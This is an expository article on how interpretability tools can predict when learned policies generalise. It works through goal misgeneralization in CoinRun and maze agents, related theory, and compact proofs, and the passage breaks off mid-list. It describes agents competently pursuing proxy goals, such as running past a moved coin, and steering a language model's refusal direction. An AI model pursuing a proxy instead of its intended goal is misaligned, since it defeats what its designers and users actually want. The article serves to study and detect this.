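# Using interpretability to find when a learned policy will hold and when it will fail

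## Learned policies, distribution shift and the tools for looking inside

In machine learning, a policy is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Programmers can write a policy by hand, but a learned policy comes from training. A neural network starts with random internal settings, and an algorithm adjusts them until the network's outputs score well. Examples include a network that takes in a game's screen and outputs a button press, a robot controller that turns camera images into motor commands, and a language model, which takes in text and chooses the next token (a word or a piece of one). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the word this way for language models trained with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

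A high training score doesn't explain why a policy does well, and the reason determines what happens when the situations change. Interpretability is the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. One use is predicting where a policy will keep working and where it will fail.

CoinRun, a simple video game, shows the problem. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for research. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles between them, some of which move. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward.

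Suppose one policy for this game goes to the coin, and another goes right and ignores the coin. On every training level, both clear the same obstacles, arrive at the same place and collect the same reward. The reward is correct, since it is given for exactly what the designers wanted, but it cannot distinguish the two policies on these levels. If the coin is moved to a ledge halfway along, the first policy stops at the ledge and the second runs past it to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin in this way and found that their trained agent generally ran past it.

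More levels of the same sort would not have helped. CoinRun generates each level from a numerical seed, so Cobbe and colleagues had a practically unlimited supply, and they kept separate levels for testing to catch networks that had memorised the training ones. But the coin is at the far right in the test levels too. A perfect score there shows that a policy copes with new arrangements of obstacles, but not which of the two policies training has produced. There are also more than two possibilities, because the coin lay next to a wall in the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, so "go to the tall wall" earned full reward as well.

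### Shift, cues and shortcuts

Moving the coin is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it now encounters. Situations similar to the training ones are in-distribution, and situations that differ from them in some way that matters are out-of-distribution (OOD). The difference has to matter because every new level differs from the old ones somehow. Changing the background may alter thousands of pixels without affecting the policy's behaviour, while moving the coin alters only a few and can make the policy fail.

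A cue is a feature of the input that the policy's output depends on. Animal psychologists have long used the word, and they call it unintended cue learning when an animal solves a task using a cue the experimenter didn't intend. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) retell a story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the skill disappeared.

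Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the same pattern in neural networks. A shortcut is a cue that predicts success in training but has no stable connection with the task. Their toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars sit at the top right or bottom left, the moons sit at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. Shape, location and a count of white pixels therefore all give the right answer. Testing the network on new pictures with the same pattern cannot show which cue it uses, but testing it on pictures with the positions shuffled can. The training pictures also don't determine that shape is the right cue and location the wrong one. That depends on what people want from the network, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Natural data contain many such pairings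 (cows usually stand on grass), and Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting much more data does not remove them.

A policy that fails under a shift can fail in different ways. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently, and the character gets stuck or dies. In goal misgeneralization, the policy competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, and the character clears every obstacle but finishes in the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues drew this distinction for reinforcement learning, and at first called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure". They took the current name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which extended the idea to any learning system.

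Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an agent in a simulated landscape that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The agent learns to do so by following an expert partner. When its view is flipped upside down, it gets stuck in one spot. When the expert is replaced with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows the new partner just as skilfully, steering round obstacles but losing reward.

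"Goal" only describes behaviour here. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The network need not represent the goal, let alone desire it. They add a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not have: the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would enable it to do the task. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. Neither definition is entirely precise. Shah and colleagues call their account of "capability" provisional, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) criticises Langosco and colleagues for not specifying how low the reward must fall. Langosco and colleagues also concede that the distinction between goal and capability failures is hard to draw for a network that only labels pictures.

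It still matters in practice, as Ngo and colleagues explain. A policy that plans might have one part that predicts where each course of action would lead and another that scores the predicted outcomes, and then take the course with the best score. Improving the predictions should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the scoring is biased, better predictions can make things worse, because the policy reaches the wrong outcome more efficiently.

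### Knowing the conditions under which a policy holds

A laboratory thermometer comes with a data sheet that gives the error to expect, say half a degree, and the range over which that figure applies, say −10 to 50 °C. Outside that range the thermometer still displays a number, which looks no different from an accurate one.

Knowing the conditions under which a policy holds means being able to describe the situations in which what it relies on still leads to the intended behaviour. The policy that moves right, for example, collects the coin if the coin is at the right end of the level or on the way there, and otherwise fails. This description applies to any mix of levels, so an average score, which depends on the mix, cannot replace it.

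Such a sheet is much harder to write for a network than for a thermometer. Few quantities affect a thermometer, and its maker knows which ones from how it is built. A network's inputs can differ from its training data in many ways, and the condition that matters may be a relation between two things, such as the coin and the end of the level, that nobody thought to write down.

Someone who already suspects that the coin's position matters in CoinRun can move the coin and watch what happens, with no need for interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make the general point that two networks can behave identically on the available tests while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Whether training produces the first kind or the second depends, according to Shah and colleagues,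 on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random values it starts with. Looking inside a network can suggest which changes are worth testing, and some of the tools can themselves test a suspicion.

### The tools

A network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its internal values or activations. Depending on how a tool uses these numbers, it can show whether a piece of information is present, whether the network uses it, or what happens if it changes. Barez and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal. CoinRun can serve as a hypothetical test case for most of them.

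**Attribution** scores each part of the input, or of the network, by how much it contributed to an output. A common version for images estimates how much a small change in each pixel would change the output and shows the results as a heat map. If the coin's pixels score low while the character runs, the coin probably had little effect on the running. Such a map is only weak evidence of what the network uses. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can produce quite different maps for the same output, that some are insensitive to the network's own parameters, and that none of them shows what the network does with the highlighted pixels.

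**Probes** test whether a network's internal values carry information about a particular property. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict that property from the values, such as whether the coin is near or far. If it succeeds on fresh levels, something in the network carries that information, though the network may never use it. The probe may also have learned a different property from the intended one, just as a policy can learn a shortcut. On the original CoinRun levels, a probe for the distance to the coin could score perfectly by reading the distance to the wall. A flexible enough probe will also find patterns in anything, so researchers use a control task. They train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones.

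**Ablation** tests whether a network uses a particular part for a behaviour. Researchers remove or neutralise the part, often by setting its values to zero or to their average, and observe what changes. If the character still jumps obstacles but no longer heads for the coin, the part mattered for heading to the coin but not for jumping. Researchers can also ablate a direction found by a probe. If *h* is the network's internal values and *w* is the probe's direction, they replace *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / |*w*|²)*w*, which removes the component of *h* along *w*, and check whether the behaviour suffers. A null result is hard to interpret because networks often carry the same information by several routes, and another route may sustain the behaviour.

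**Activation patching** replaces internal values with values from another run instead of deleting them. For example, a researcher can run the policy on two levels that differ only in the coin's position and copy some internal values from the first run into the second. The score is the resulting change in a measure of the output, such as the probability of a step to the left. If the character in the second level then heads for the coin's position in the first, the copied values encode a location and the policy acts on it. An internal quantity is a causal variable if changing it alters the output in the way a stated high-level account predicts. Here the account would be "the character goes wherever this value points".

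Single neurons make poor targets for ablation and patching because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, provides other targets, called features. It is a second network that learns to approximate the internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary of directions: *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary and nearly all the numbers in *z* are zero. One feature might be active when an enemy is near, and another when the coin is in view. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which is evidence only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues caution that many features may have no causal role, so researchers still need ablation and patching to test whether the policy uses them.

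**Steering** tests how changing a network's internal values affects its behavior. Researchers choose a direction *v* and add a multiple of it to the internal values *h* while the network runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. The direction is often a difference of averages. For a language model, *v* might be the average internal values on requests that the model refuses, minus the average on matched requests that it answers. Adding *v* should then make refusal more likely, and if it does, the direction influences refusal. The mechanism may still be unclear, and a direction that works on one kind of input may not work on another.

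The remaining option is to build a **readable policy** from the start. A decision tree chooses an action through a chain of simple tests that anyone can follow, such as "is there lava ahead?". SYMPOL, a method in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), produces policies of this form. One experiment uses a grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner during training. A reader can check whether any test in the tree refers to the goal. Reading the tree then answers all three questions. This works only if the tests use quantities that people understand, such as coordinates or object types. A tree over thousands of raw pixels would be about as hard to understand as a neural network.

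Every tool except the readable policy gives an explanation that is separate from the network and can be persuasive but wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation the network actually performs.

### Finding, predicting and adjusting

Researchers use these tools to find what a policy relies on, predict when it will fail, and adjust what it does. Success at one of these tasks guarantees little about the others.

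Knowing that a CoinRun policy goes right and ignores the coin is not enough to predict how often it will fail. That also depends on where the coins are in the new levels, because a character that ignores coins will sometimes run into one by accident. Prediction can also work without knowing what a model has learned. A probe that flags a language model's likely mistakes is useful even if nobody knows what the probe detects. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats prediction as a separate problem: given an agent's training history and its behaviour in familiar situations, or that of similar agents, what will it do in unfamiliar ones? A common score for predictors of failure is AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random failure above a random success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

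Barez and colleagues stress that a researcher can identify a mechanism and confirm it by intervention, yet still be unable to adjust the behaviour reliably, because other parts of the network may compensate and an intervention that works in one setting can fail in another. Adjustment is also possible without understanding the network's internals. For example, a designer can make "go right" a losing policy by scattering the coins during training.

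## What theory says about behaviour in untested conditions

Many different functions fit any finite set of training examples, and those functions can disagree about every input outside the set. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence leaves open which of several hypotheses is true. The two CoinRun policies, one heading right and the other heading for the coin, are a small example.

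Watching a policy more closely doesn't necessarily help predict what it will do in untested conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how well each treatment works on its training patients, and it always picks the one it expects to work better. A hospital wants to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value, and needs to predict which treatment it will prescribe.

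Bellot and colleagues give two causal models of the disease. Both imply the same statistics for the training patients, with treatment A leaving two in five healthy and B three in five, and the same breakdown by blood pressure. Their predictions differ for the new patients. Under one model, A would leave one in five healthy and B four in five. Under the other, A would leave four in five healthy and B two in five. The system could be relying on either model, and someone who has seen only its decisions and their results cannot tell which, so they cannot predict which treatment it will prescribe to the new patients.

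Sometimes observation does rule a choice out. In this example, an observer could be sure that the system won't choose A for the new patients only if

*P*(*z* and healthy, under B) + *P*(*z* and ill, under A) > 1,

where *z* is the blood pressure that the drug produces and each term is a share of the training patients. Here the sum is 2/5 + 1/5. Since the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither term can exceed the share of training patients who had blood pressure *z*, so the sum can pass 1 only if more than half of them had it already. Past behaviour is most informative about conditions that were common in training anyway.

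Bellot and colleagues prove that if an observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, and not how, a system's past behaviour does not rule out any decision it might make after the change. This holds even though they assume that the system maximises its expected reward and that the observer can measure that reward. If the system has learned a proxy instead, and nobody knows how closely the proxy follows the reward, the observer again cannot rule out any decision.

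### The odds of catching a proxy by testing

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides definitions that can be used to work out how likely ordinary testing is to reveal a proxy goal. In its example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A level is one layout of the maze.

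A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible true reward. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of *C*-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

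Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and α is 2%. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.02 of average reward in training, which is well within the margin by which real training misses the optimum. If β is 90% and *C* is 0.5, the same mouse can lose more than 0.45 in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that whenever α is no larger than the margin of error in training, some policy counts as good enough in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short there by more than β*C*. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

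If a fraction α of training levels separate the cheese from the corner, the probability that 100 randomly drawn training levels include none of them is (1 − α)^100. This is about 13% at α = 2% and about 90% at α = 0.1%. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one separating level, a tester needs about 150 levels at α = 2% and about 3,000 at α = 0.1%. If α is zero, as in the original CoinRun levels, the tester will never draw one, however large the sample.

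Even a tester who draws such a level may not learn much from it. Two failures in 100 look like the occasional mistakes of a good policy, and the tester would have to notice what the two levels had in common.

The main argument for inspecting a policy's internals is that the computation behind its behaviour may be visible without waiting for a rare layout. A mouse that heads for the corner presumably does so on ordinary levels too, where its score doesn't reveal this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on separating levels once they have identified them, and inspection might help with identifying them.

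### Interpretations have the same problem

A researcher who interprets a network using its training data can run into underdetermination again. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it writes "El doctor". One neuron determines whether the model writes the masculine "el". In the toy training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so the researcher can't tell from that data whether the neuron detects doctors or men. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. If it detects men, the model is only passing on what the sentence states.

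The training data contain male doctors, for whom the neuron is active, and women with other jobs, for whom it isn't. The data include no female doctors or men with other jobs. Since the neuron could be active or inactive for each of these missing groups, four rules fit the data equally well. The neuron might respond to doctors, to men, to anyone who is either, or only to people who are both.

Ablation doesn't help distinguish the four rules. Switching the neuron off would turn "el" into "la" under all of them, because ablation tests the neuron's effect on the output, and the open question is what activates it. A probe trained on the same sentences wouldn't help either.

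Finding the neuron still helps, because it narrows an open-ended search to two kinds of sentence, and a few examples of each would settle the question. This works in the example because someone has already named both concepts. In a real network, the list of things that happen to accompany "doctor" has no obvious end. Lee and colleagues say an interpretation should hold on out-of-distribution inputs as well as familiar ones before anyone uses it to judge a model, and some interpretations of real networks have failed this requirement.

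### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way of stating an interpretation precisely enough to test it by intervention. The translation model can serve as the example.

The researcher first writes a high-level causal model, which is a short procedure with named variables. The "doctor" model computes a variable *D*, which is true if the person is a doctor, and outputs "el" if *D* is true and "la" otherwise. The "male" model does the same with *M*, which is true if the person is a man.

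Next, the researcher proposes a location in the network for each variable. Here the location is the neuron, but in larger networks it is more often a direction in a layer's internal values. Researchers may use an algorithm to search for the direction that fits best.

They then carry out interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the high-level model predicts the result. Each intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. For example, the base could be a sentence about a female nurse and the source a sentence about a male doctor. In the high-level model, the researchers run the base sentence but give *D* the value it has for the source sentence, which changes the output from "la" to "el". In the network, they run the base sentence with the neuron's value copied from the source run and check whether the output changes in the same way.

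Repeating this over many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the prediction. A score of 100% means that, for the pairs tested, the location affects the output exactly as the variable does in the high-level model. This does not guarantee the same result for pairs built from other kinds of input.

That restriction matters in practice. Suppose the neuron really detects men. On the training sentences *D* and *M* always agree, so the "doctor" model and the "male" model make identical predictions and both score 100%. If the researcher adds female doctors and men with other jobs, so that all four groups are equally common, the "male" model still scores 100% but the "doctor" model drops to 50%, because it is wrong whenever the source sentence comes from an added group. If the added groups make up only a share α of the sentences,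 the "doctor" model scores 1 − α, which is 98% at α = 2%. A mouse that always goes to the corner could get the same 98% on random training levels. Random sampling is therefore as weak a test of an interpretation as it is of a policy, and the researcher has to look for inputs on which rival interpretations make different predictions.

A flexible enough search for a location can produce a match by itself, so researchers usually restrict the search to simple directions and compute the score on pairs that it didn't use. Patched values can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its output in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally operates. Despite these limits, researchers have used causal abstraction to predict which inputs language models will get wrong.

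### What coping with every shift requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model consists of a graph showing which variables directly influence which others, together with the probabilities involved. It can be used to predict the effects of changing a variable, as well as which values usually occur together.

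The theorem's measure of success is regret, the gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible average. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule (such as setting it to a constant or moving an object a set distance), and random mixtures of these. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every such shift, anyone who knows its policy under each shift can reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the reward. The model has no errors when δ is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for any of these shifts.

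The proof extracts probabilities from the points at which an agent switches decisions. Suppose a system decides whether to flag the patients on a ward as ill. Flagging gains 1 point for each ill patient and loses 1 for each well one. On a new ward, a share *q* of the patients have taken a certain drug and the rest are definitely well. The system is told *q* but can't tell the patients apart, so it flags everyone or no one. It starts flagging when *q* reaches 0.8, so the expected gain and loss must balance there. If *p* is the probability that a patient who has taken the drug is ill, then 0.8 × (2*p* − 1) = 0.2, so *p* = 0.625. The same procedure with patients who have not taken the drug gives another probability, and if the two differ, the drug affects the disease. This works because the system's decisions can be optimal at every value of *q* only if they reflect the correct value of *p*.

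The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent has low regret under every local intervention on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this only strengthens the result, since coping with unknown shifts is harder.
- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise, one fixed policy would do everywhere.
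- The agent's decision doesn't change any of the variables that affect its reward. Labelling pictures meets this condition and steering a robot doesn't.

The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments, in which a variable influences the reward without ever changing its average.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, and shows how to apply it to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the situation.

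Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion result about new goals instead of new environments. Their agent sees the whole state of a finite environment and receives goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals. Its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its policy then determines the probability *P* of each transition between states to within

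√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent with *n* = 51, a transition probability of 0.5 can be estimated from the policy to within 0.1. A transition probability of 0.01 can be estimated to within about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very good at long tasks without having learned much about rare events, and a shift in conditions may make those events common. Richens and colleagues show that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the transitions.

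None of this shows that people can read a causal model out of a network. The reconstruction requires the agent's policy under every shift. Nobody has that information for a policy that hasn't been tested in new conditions, and anyone who did could see the failures directly. Bellot and colleagues' medical example describes the realistic situation, where behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine the causal model.

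The theorems also don't show where in the network the model is. Richens and Everitt call a sufficiently robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This describes the whole mapping from observations and shifts to decisions, so it doesn't imply that any layer contains a recognisable graph. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Their algorithm doesn't use the network's internal values. Richens and Everitt are more hopeful, and argue that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a capable and robust enough controller. But their method needs someone to supply the variables and the reward function at the start, and finding the right variables is most of the work when a policy is trained on raw images or text.

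The result also applies only to agents that already have low regret under distribution shift. The CoinRun agent that runs past the moved coin has high regret under that shift, so we can't use the result to infer what it knows. Even a good model of the environment doesn't determine what a policy does with it. A mouse with a perfect map of the maze can still go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

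### Proofs built on mechanistic accounts

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to prove a guarantee about its accuracy. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each started from different random values, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time.

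A transformer uses weights called attention to set how much each item in its input counts. These networks give a number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, and then copy whatever they attend to.

Each proof has two parts: a program that computes a figure from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this figure can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. For every part of the network that the explanation leaves out, the program assumes the worst. An accurate explanation leaves less to assume the worst about, so it should give a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues compared 102 versions, including these:

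| What the proof relies on | Accuracy it guarantees (average) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running every possible input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Splitting the network into its main parts | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Most of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Most of the mechanism, minus one refinement based on it | 34.9% | 2 million |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times less computation than running the network on every sequence because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on the relevant simple sequences, it is also right on sequences that mix them.

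These figures are averages over a uniform distribution, in which each of the 16.8 million possible sequences is equally likely. Gross and colleagues note that the method extends to other distributions, but someone has to specify the distribution first. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on about 790,000 sequences. If new conditions made some sequences up to ten times as likely as before, the guarantee would fall to about 53%, and if they consisted entirely of those 790,000 sequences, there would be no guarantee.

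The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Running the network on every input is already impractical for slightly larger tasks, and proofs that need less computation run into what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. In their networks, the main component of the attention calculation is about 620 times as large as the next one, so ignoring the rest does little harm in practice. But the calculation multiplies several matrices together, and if the proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the small errors combine in the worst possible way, it guarantees almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in real networks. If so, the problem would be worse in networks deeper than theirs, which have a single layer.

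Later work has used the method mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way of scoring any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies them to a dispute over how trained networks combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of shuffling four objects. Earlier researchers had proposed two different algorithms for these networks. The 2024 paper proposes a third account and converts all three into proofs. Its own account gives higher guaranteed accuracy from shorter proofs. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guarantee comes close to the true accuracy, which is strong evidence that the account is right about them. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, since either a wrong account or an overly pessimistic proof could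 produce it.

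## Case studies of game-playing networks examined from the inside

The networks in those proofs have a single layer and do one small calculation. Networks that play video games are much larger, and published studies explain only parts of their computation. Researchers check these explanations by experiment, usually in one trained network. From 2020 to 2024, each new study reused a network, tool or technique from earlier ones. Two studies of the puzzle game Sokoban followed in 2025. In one, researchers used an account of a network's mechanism to make it solve levels it had failed.

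### Object features in CoinRun

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four co-workers analyzed the internals of a network that plays CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level. The network takes in one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory. One output, the policy, gives a probability for each of nine buttons or button combinations. The other, the value function, estimates the chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for the time it will take. In this design, called an actor-critic, the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic, whose estimates guide the actor's training but don't choose the buttons.

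To find which objects in the game raised or lowered the critic's estimate, Hilton's team applied attribution to a layer in the middle of the network. The layer's values form 32 small grids called channels, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Let *a* be the layer's values for an image and *F*(*a*) the estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. The attribution of each value is the value times the average slope of *F* with respect to it, along a straight line from all zeros to *a*. These attributions add up to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0), so apart from a constant they divide the whole estimate among places and channels. An algorithm then reduced the channels to a few groups, and the team named each group by looking at the image patches that activated it most. They found groups for coins, buzzsaws (spinning blades that kill the character) and enemies moving left.

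The network failed on about 1 level in 200. The team went through some of these failures frame by frame and could usually tell what had gone wrong. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it could not account for the hidden buzzsaw, and the character drifted too far right to avoid it when it reappeared. In another, the platform where the character was about to land dropped below the edge of the picture, and the character fell short. Both failures suggest that the policy holds when everything relevant is in view. However, the team picked the examples by hand, so they don't show how often each cause occurs.

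They also searched for moments when the critic's estimate changed suddenly for no good reason. Once it rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the character, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the character did.

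This kind of attribution can mislead, so the team tested two of the features by removing them. For each feature, they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the feature's direction, which is equivalent to ablating that direction. They ran each version on 10,000 levels, and the table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
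|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit raised failures from the hazard it targeted and left the others almost unchanged. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the 0.97.) This is good evidence that the features do what their names suggest. But removing the buzzsaw feature produced only 39% of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws produced, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Further editing raised this to about 50% before the network's other abilities suffered. Someone who knew only about the main feature would correctly predict which hazard becomes more dangerous without it, but would overestimate the increase in failures.

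### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton's team found interpretable features mainly in the one layer that locates objects. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects between game levels, but it draws the artwork from a small stock and never changes the rules. The team proposed that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. They reasoned that without this diversity a network can memorise specific details, which don't correspond to anything a person would name.

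To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The figures below are averaged over the networks, and those in the last column are also averaged over the researchers.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
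|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so training performance did not reveal the differences between them. In a network trained on 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how long each level takes. The network's features also picked out irrelevant background objects.

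The judgements were rough, and for one of the 100-level networks, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable while the other called only 8.75% interpretable. The team admitted that the smoothness of the critic's estimate could reveal the number of levels, and that they had stopped collecting judgements once the trend looked clear, which biases the result. They called the data illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

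Even if the hypothesis is right, readable features do not guarantee that a policy will hold under a given shift. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels endlessly but always puts the coin at the end. Hilton's team noticed a related difficulty with attribution: coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network can divide credit between them in different ways. If the critic's estimate ought to rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The attributions would differ even though the network would behave much the same on ordinary levels.

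### What the coin feature failed to predict

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early account of the moved-coin experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) report in a footnote that they also ran the network published by Hilton's team on levels with moved coins. (jbkjr is a username on the forum LessWrong.) Like their own agents, the network went past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to run into the coin. Attribution had given positive value to a recognisable coin feature in this network, but anyone who took that as a sign that the policy pursued coins would have made the wrong prediction.

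jbkjr and Langosco then repeated the feature analysis on the moved-coin levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. No single feature picked out coins any more, and several features mixed them with buzzsaws or patches of coloured ground. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive", since the network was evidently sensitive to the coin in some way. They found it more telling that, over one whole episode, the critic's estimate rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than when the coin did.

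Hilton objected to the method in a comment under the post, and nobody in the thread answered him. He agreed that the behaviour was real. But CoinRun exists in two slightly different versions, and his team had trained its network on the older one, while the moved-coin levels came from the newer one. This put the levels further from the training data than the experimenters had realised. The experimenters had also used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to display and to compute attribution for them. The old coin feature might still have carried some value but been too weak to be selected. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and computing attribution on the shifted ones. If the coin's attribution still fell, the experimenters could ask whether the feature had become less active or the critic had come to depend on it less.

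The conference paper that Langosco and colleagues published the following year uses different measurements that don't involve selecting features. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Simple attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They also trained and tested their agents on the same version of the game, which avoids the mismatch.

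The agent could still have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time, yet the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. So the actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. The attribution work mostly explained the critic, and someone relying on even a perfect explanation of the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent stops at the wall.

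The agents did not ignore the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect the moved coin by accident if it were invisible, and their agents collected it somewhat more often than that. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. As the theory section explained, a proxy can survive training when 2% of levels separate it from the goal, but it doesn't have to. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the top-right corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

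### Cheese or corner in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of those maze networks more closely. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and in a few mazes it reaches neither.

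Mini and colleagues first tried to predict which goal would win. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner part at some square, which they called the decision square. A simple statistical model then used three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

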